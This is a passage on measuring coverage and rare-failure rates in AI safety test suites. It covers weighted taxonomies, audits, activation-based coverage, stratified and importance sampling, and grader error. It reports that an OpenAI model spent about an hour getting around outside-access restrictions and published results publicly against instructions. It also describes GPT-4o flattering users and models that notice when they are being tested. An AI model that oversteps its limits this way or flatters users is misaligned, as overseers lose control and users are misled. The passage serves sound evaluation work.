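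Testers can reduce this drawback by keeping broad cells for the score and labelling each prompt with its language, length and attack type, so that they can regroup the results later. But if they try enough groupings, they will find some that look bad by chance, so they need to use new prompts to retest any group that looks bad. Regrouping also cannot show how the model handles a combination that the suite never included.

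### Regions with no cell

A situation that the taxonomy omits has no weight, so it cannot lower the score. Suppose the assistant in the five-cell example also receives one message of another kind for every four in the table, and that a failure there has a severity of 10. A cell for these messages would have a weight of 2.50. Adding it would lower suite B's coverage from 88.1% to 79.4%. A suite that tested all five original cells, whose testers could honestly have reported full coverage, would fall from 100% to 90.1%.

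In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, after testing that had a gap of this kind. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

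The update generally did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying the related problem of emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process. A taxonomy can therefore lack a cell for a harm the organisation already knows about, because no one has turned the concern into a test.

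Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their unease against good test results and positive user reactions, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. A weighted total would have made the testers' case even harder to argue, because they had only a vague worry to set against a score of 95% or 99%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving a model that can work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured. Once, OpenAI told it to post some results only on an internal channel, but it followed a public project's instructions instead. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on outside access, but this one kept trying for about an hour, got around them and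 published the results.

The difficulty arose partly because the company's controls examined individual actions. A long sequence of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks acceptable. If the cells of a taxonomy describe single actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, no cell describes the sequence, so even thorough testing of every cell would not reveal the problem.

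OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but tests based on incidents can only be written after the incidents happen. The company concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

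### Audits and reserves

Open-ended auditing can find some of these situations before release. The auditor talks to the model, follows up on anything strange and adds a category if one is missing, instead of filling cells. OpenAI's experts do this informally before each ChatGPT update, and the automated audit in its deployment simulation does something similar with real conversations. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give such checks more weight, block releases over qualitative concerns if necessary, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

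Audits take experts' time, depend on taste and don't show what share of a model's behaviour the auditors have seen. Auditors may also raise false alarms, and a company that delayed every release for a vague complaint would release very little. The GPT-4o case shows the opposite danger, since the auditors noticed something but had no agreed way to stop the release.

A tester can look for risks the taxonomy misses by reserving part of the suite for tests that belong to no cell. The prompts might come from user complaints, testers' hunches or randomly drawn conversations. If several of the resulting failures fit no existing cell, the taxonomy has a gap and the coverage figure was too high. If all of them fit, this is only weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because the people who chose the prompts may share the blind spots of the people who designed the taxonomy.

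A reserve lowers the score. If a tester with 1,200 prompts and twelve equally weighted cells sets aside 120, the other 1,080 bring ten cells to a standard of 100 responses and an eleventh to 80. Coverage falls from 100% to 90% with partial credit for the eleventh cell, or to 83% without it. The reserved prompts may reveal the most important failure but add nothing to the score, so it is best to fix the size of the reserve before testing starts.

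### Coverage measured inside the model

*RACC* measures coverage by a model's internal states instead of by cells. It assumes that prompts that raise different safety concerns produce different states.

1. The researchers feed the model 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of an existing collection, and record its internal state in four middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most.
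2. For each test prompt, they measure how far the model's state lies along each direction: f = v·(h − μ). Here h is the state that the prompt produces, μ is the average state for the 100 prompts, and v is the direction.
3. They calculate six coverage scores from these measurements and average the changes in them.

Three of the scores treat each direction separately. They count how many directions the suite activates strongly, how many are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and how many intensity levels the suite reaches. The other three concern combinations. They count how many of 32 clusters of similar prompts the suite visits, how many pairs of directions a single prompt activates together, and how many clusters have a prompt far from their centre.

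The researchers tested the method by adding different kinds of prompts to a basic suite and measuring how much the coverage rose. They compared their measure with older neuron-coverage measures, which record how the model's individual units respond, whether or not those units are related to safety. The table gives average increases for three models with about seven billion parameters, on two collections of harmful prompts.

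| Prompts added | *RACC*, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | *RACC*, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings of existing requests | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The new measure gives most credit for successful attacks and very little for harmless requests. It is also useful for choosing prompts. In a test on SorryBench, half the candidate prompts were harmless or mere rewordings. When the version based on separate directions was used to select the first half of the pool, 75% of the selected prompts were worth testing. With the neuron measures, only 25% were, which is worse than choosing at random.

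The method is less helpful for finding regions that nobody has thought of, because the 100 starting prompts come from known categories. In another experiment, the starting prompts came from only two categories of harm. Suites that included one of those categories scored 10% lower on average than suites that included both, and suites that included neither scored 25% lower. *RACC* reasonably presents this as evidence that the measure responds to specific safety concepts, but the result also means that a suite gets less credit for testing a new kind of harm than for testing a familiar one.

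Sycophancy would probably have been a difficult case for the measure, which deliberately gives little credit for harmless requests. GPT-4o's users did not need to make a harmful request to get a harmful response. The measure also separates harmful from harmless requests imperfectly. In a case study, the prompt that most increased the score for pairs of directions was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

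An internal measure may help check a taxonomy by showing where it separates requests that the model treats alike. In one model, the strongest direction responded to requests about both fake news and fake reviews, which the collection had put in different categories. However, the measure requires access to the model's internal states, which outsiders lack for closed models, and the researchers have tested it only on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

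### Suites built to raise the score

The gaps so far have been oversights, but a tester who chooses cells to maximise the weighted score will create gaps on purpose. Suppose a tester has enough prompts for three of the assistant's five cells and picks the three that give the highest weighted score.

| Weight | Best three cells | Score | Cells left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic share | 1, 2 and 3 | 99% | Low-resource self-harm, biological weapons |
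| Traffic share × severity | 2, 3 and 5 | 92.6% | Harassment, low-resource self-harm |
| The same, with biological weapons at 10,000 | 2, 3 and 5 | 87.7% | Harassment, low-resource self-harm |
| The same, with biological weapons at 3,100 | 2, 3 and 4 | 92.2% | Harassment, biological weapons |

The second choice beats suite B's 88.1% but leaves 70% of the assistant's messages untested. Three of the four rows leave out the low-resource language, although a failure there does a hundred times as much harm as one in the harassment cell. The score gives even less reason to test that language if its prompts cost more, as they probably would if native speakers had to write and grade them. At three times the usual cost, the language's cell adds less to the score per dollar than harassment does, so the tester would fill it last.

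The weights are estimates, and a low weight may reflect missing data or poor service more than low risk. A tester who follows the weights strictly will skip the low-weight cells and never collect the results that could show those weights are wrong. Skipping these cells might be a reasonable use of a small budget if the weights were exactly right and every cell needed the same number of tests whatever the model's weaknesses.

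Neuron coverage is an extreme example of an exploitable measure. In the experiments with *RACC*, adding harmless requests raised neuron coverage more than adding successful attacks did, on both collections. A tester rewarded for neuron coverage could therefore raise their score by padding the suite with ordinary questions. Weighted coverage by cells is harder to inflate this way, but easy prompts still raise it as much as difficult ones, because it counts whether a cell has enough graded responses and not how difficult the prompts were.

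One partial remedy is to give less credit for each further test in the same cell, as Stoelinga and Timmer's formula does. If a cell's credit instead rises in a straight line until the cell is complete, a tester finishes the heaviest cell before starting the next. With the invented one-in-twenty weakness used earlier, the first 50 responses bring a cell's credit to 0.86 and the next 50 bring it to 0.99. The second 50 responses on biological weapons would then add 1.3 units of weight, while the first 50 on fraud would add 1.7, so the tester would move on to fraud sooner. This spreads the tests more widely, but it depends on guesses about how common and how visible weaknesses are, and a very light cell can still get no tests.

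It is more reliable to choose some cells by a rule that ignores the score. A tester with twenty low-weight cells could test four of them at each release, in rotation, so that each cell is tested once every five releases. A weakness that appears just after a cell is tested could go unnoticed for the next four releases, which may be too long for a severe harm but acceptable for a mild one. Successive suites would also contain different cells, so a tester comparing the safety of a new model with that of the last would have to run the old model on the new cells as well.

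## How to test rare regions with a limited number of prompts

Once a rule brings a rare cell into the suite, the tester still has to decide how many prompts to give it. Suppose a tester can run 10,000 prompts for the assistant in the five-cell example and draws them at random in proportion to traffic. On average, 7,000 will be about harassment and one will be about biological weapons. The chance of drawing no biological weapons prompts is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 37%.

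A single prompt is weak evidence about a model's failure rate. A model that fails at a rate f passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. After n passes, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. For small rates, the cutoff is where n × f is about 3, which gives the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 passes, while a minimum of 30 responses can show only that it is below about 10%. A sample drawn in proportion to traffic would need about 3 million prompts to include 300 on biological weapons.

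OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays recent conversations with a new model, has the same limitation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, the same failure would happen about 80 times a week.

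Discovering a new kind of failure takes more than one example. When the team searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, it assumed it would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. This gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. In the five-cell example, a new failure confined to the biological weapons cell would have to affect 29% of that cell's messages to reach the threshold.

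### Sampling each cell separately

In stratified sampling, the tester chooses the number of prompts for each cell, measures each cell's failure rate, and then corrects the total for the cells' true shares:

Expected harm per message = Σ (traffic share × severity × failure rate)

Adding prompts to a cell makes the estimate of its failure rate more precise but doesn't change how much the cell counts towards the total. The tester can therefore run thousands of prompts on biological weapons without exaggerating how often users ask about them.

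One option is to divide the prompts among cells in proportion to each cell's traffic share times its severity. These weights add up to 22.69 in the example. The table compares this method with dividing the prompts by traffic share alone. Each upper limit is the highest failure rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with every test in that cell passing.

| Cell | Prompts by traffic | Upper limit | Prompts by traffic × severity | Upper limit |
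|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harassment in English | 7,000 | 0.04% | 309 | 1.0% |
| 2. Fraud in English | 2,000 | 0.15% | 881 | 0.34% |
| 3. Self-harm in long English conversations | 900 | 0.33% | 3,967 | 0.08% |
| 4. Self-harm in a low-resource language | 99 | 3.0% | 436 | 0.7% |
| 5. Biological weapons | 1 | 95% | 4,407 | 0.07% |

Multiplying each upper limit by the cell's weight gives the most harm that could remain undetected there. Allocating prompts in proportion to traffic times severity makes this about 0.0068 units per message in every cell, because a cell with ten times the weight gets ten times the prompts. Allocating them in proportion to traffic alone makes it range from 0.0003 units per message for harassment to 9.5 for biological weapons.

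Uncertainty about severity also matters less for allocating prompts than for the coverage score. If the biological weapons severity is 10,000 instead of 100,000, the cell gets 730 prompts instead of 4,407. If none of them produces a failure, that is still enough to show that the cell's failure rate is probably below about 0.4%.

Estimating how often real users get unsafe responses requires the correction for true shares. Suppose, with invented rates, that the assistant fails on 2% of harassment messages, 1% of fraud messages, 1% of long English conversations about self-harm, 10% of self-harm messages in the low-resource language and 0.1% of biological weapons messages. If the 10,000 prompts are allocated in proportion to traffic times severity, about 103 responses would be unsafe, or 1.03%. Real users would get unsafe responses to 1.79% of their messages, because harassment is much more common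 in traffic than in the suite.

The expected harm is 0.014 + 0.020 + 0.090 + 0.099 + 0.010 = 0.233 units per message. The low-resource language contributes more than any other cell, although it has less than 1% of the traffic, and a developer who had only the pooled 1.03% would not know to start there.

### When the weights give a good allocation

The estimate of expected harm is most precise when the number of prompts in each cell is proportional to

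w·√(f·(1 − f))

Here w is the cell's weight and f is its failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, so cells with more variable results get more prompts. If every cell has the same failure rate, the best allocation is proportional to the weights.

Suppose every cell fails 1% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.227 units per message. Allocating prompts in proportion to traffic times severity estimates this harm with a standard error of 0.023. Giving each cell 2,000 prompts gives a standard error about a third larger, at 0.030. Allocating prompts in proportion to traffic alone gives a standard error of about 1.0, which is more than four times the expected harm and makes the estimate useless.

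The weights still work fairly well when the failure rates differ. For the rates of 0.1% to 10% in the previous example, the best allocation would cut the biological weapons prompts from 4,407 to about 1,750 and raise those in the low-resource language from 436 to about 1,650. It would need about 6,500 prompts to match the precision of the weighted allocation with 10,000.

Since nobody knows the failure rates in advance, a tester might first run a pilot of 300 prompts per cell and use the results to allocate the other 8,500. But if a cell has no failures in the pilot, its estimated rate is zero, and the formula gives it no more prompts. To avoid this, the tester can add half a failure to the count and one test to the total, as Williams and colleagues do when they turn counts into rates. A cell with no failures in 300 tests then has an estimated rate of 0.17%. For a catastrophic cell, the tester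 may still want to keep the larger allocation, because ruling out a failure there matters more than a precise average over all cells.

Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, measured the unreliability of ordinary software by the expected cost of failures in use, so that severe failures count for more than mild ones. He then derived the distribution of test inputs that gives an unbiased estimate of this cost with the smallest possible variance.

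His method uses importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a distribution that differs from real use, then multiplies each result by the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. If biological weapons prompts make up 44% of the test but 0.01% of traffic, each result in that cell counts about 1/4,400 as much as it would in a sample of ordinary traffic. The tester then multiplies the result by the cell's severity weight of 100,000. Stratified sampling applies the same correction to whole cells, which is more practical for language models because testers can estimate a cell's share of traffic but not the probability of every possible message.

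Machine-learning researchers took time to adopt methods like these. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two recent studies that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components. Both were attempts to reduce the number of tests through better sampling, and one used stratified sampling.

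### Finding any failure

A well-known theorem appears to favour dividing prompts in proportion to traffic. In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng proved that if a tester splits a program's inputs into equal parts and runs the same number of tests in each, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as with random testing. According to *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1995), Chen and Yu extended this to parts of unequal size, as long as the number of tests in each part is proportional to its size. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) adds that, under certain conditions, no other allocation guarantees this wherever the failures are.

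With n random tests and an overall failure rate F, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. If the tester divides the tests among cells, the chance of missing every failure is the product of (1 − fᵢ)^nᵢ over all cells, where fᵢ is the failure rate in cell i and nᵢ is the number of tests there. When each cell's number of tests is proportional to its size, this product is at most (1 − F)ⁿ, the chance of missing every failure with random tests. In the theorem, size means the number of possible inputs, but the same algebra works if size means traffic share and the random tests come from real traffic.

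However, the theorem concerns the chance of finding at least one failure of any kind. Chen and colleagues state that they treat all faults equally. The table shows the effect for 100 prompts in the five-cell example, using the earlier failure rates of 0.1% to 10%.

| Chance of finding | Prompts by traffic (70, 20, 9, 1, 0) | Prompts by traffic × severity (3, 9, 40, 4, 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 84% | 64% |
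| A self-harm failure | 18% | 56% |
| A biological weapons failure | 0% | 4% |

Dividing prompts by traffic is more likely to find at least one failure because it mostly tests harassment, where the model fails fairly often. But it is much worse at finding the most harmful failures, and its advantage over purely random testing is only about a tenth of a percentage point here.

Frankl and colleagues suggest that the chance of finding any failure may be a good guide to when to stop testing. If a suite was very likely to find a failure and found none, the tester has good reason for confidence. But if prompts are allocated by traffic, that confidence would not extend to biological weapons, which the suite never tested. Chen and colleagues cite a similar objection by Voas and others, who argued that testers must also examine the "rare region" of inputs that users rarely send. Software that has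 passed only ordinary tests, they argued, may not handle unusual events.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour in one randomly sampled reply. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.001, and a single test would almost certainly record a pass.

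The method uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values, gives reason to expect a straight line at the top end of many distributions.

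In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is typically one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third for each further tenfold increase gives about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for 100,000. A tester whose 1,000 prompts all failed to produce the behaviour could therefore predict that someone would eventually find a prompt that produces it fairly often.

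Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

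The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method did so 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72%.

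Checking for one specific sentence is a crude test because a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

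The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. The accuracy figures therefore show how well the method extrapolates to more prompts, but not to prompts from a different distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. In the five-cell example, a forecast based on English fraud prompts would not apply to self-harm conversations in the low-resource language. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real messages requires a factor of a million.

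### Newer methods for rare failures

Measuring a very low elicitation probability normally takes thousands of replies to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any attack technique. The table shows the share of questions that got a harmful answer from each of five small open models.

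| Model | One reply, always choosing the likeliest next word | At least one of 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's output to avoid generating so many replies. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered model writes a particular harmful reply once in ten attempts and the original would write it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

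The researchers also had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the questions 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to attack the model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. If a model passes 300 tests on one prompt, the tester can therefore put an upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt only. To bound the failure rate of a whole cell, the tester needs 300 prompts that vary as much as users' messages do.

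Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst result on unseen prompts, and found the forecasts reliable. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings into test and deployment sets at random, so almost every original question had versions in both. It is easier to predict responses to new wordings of familiar questions than to new kinds of request.

This approach requires access to the model's parameters. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that requires only the model's replies. RareTrap turns random numbers into prompts, keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, and searches near them for prompts with even more extreme responses. If it keeps the most extreme tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final prompts produce the target behaviour, the estimated probability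 of that behaviour is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

Eshra and colleagues tried this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that as few as 200 tests can be enough. But they measured only excessively long and repetitive replies, which a program can score without judging harm. The prompts are strings of words that depend on how another language model represents its vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially depending on which model was used. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

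Two other recent methods estimate how common a failure is by concentrating tests where failure seems likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests the inputs on which a model tends to fail more often than others, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but shift their effort towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in a failure. An ordinary search for attacks doesn't measure how common a failure is, because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

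Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of OpenAI's simulation could estimate rare risks by sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. This could still miss risks from abilities that only the new model has.

### Unrealistic prompts

In the five-cell example, a million messages include only about 100 on biological weapons, so a tester who needs 4,407 prompts will have to write most of them. Suppose real requests in this cell get a harmful response 1% of the time, but the tester's less skilful versions get one only 0.1% of the time. The tester would find about four failures and calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.23%, which excludes the true rate. Adding more prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.1%.

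Artificial prompts may also change the model's behaviour because it can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They also found that the model discussed the oversight process in its private reasoning in 62–76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The figures for a biological weapons suite could be quite different, because these were not tests of dangerous requests.

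A tester can make the prompts more realistic by varying real messages, or by asking people who know the subject or language to write new ones. The tester can then check whether a second model can distinguish the new prompts from real messages. This check is weak when there are only 100 real messages to compare. Those messages may also leave out requests from the most skilful attackers, if they were disguised so well that the developer counted them in another cell.

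### When grader errors outnumber failures

Suppose the biological weapons cell has a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. Of 4,407 responses, the grader would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about 44. The measured failure rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Adding prompts would not correct this, because the number of false alarms would grow in proportion.

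If the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly, a correction is simple:

f = (m − e) / (s − e)

In this formula, m is the measured rate, e is the share of safe responses that the grader wrongly flags, and s is the share of real failures that it catches. In the example, the corrected rate is (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But if the tester knows only that e is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.3% down to a meaningless negative number.

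Grader errors matter more for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 answers one particular question harmfully about five times in a trillion. To confirm that figure, a grader would have to wrongly flag safe replies even less often. They list fallible judges among their method's limitations.

With only 48 flagged responses, an expert can read them all and remove the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 4,359 responses that passed. If the expert reads 300 of those and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of missed failures, which is still ten times the true failure rate in the cell.
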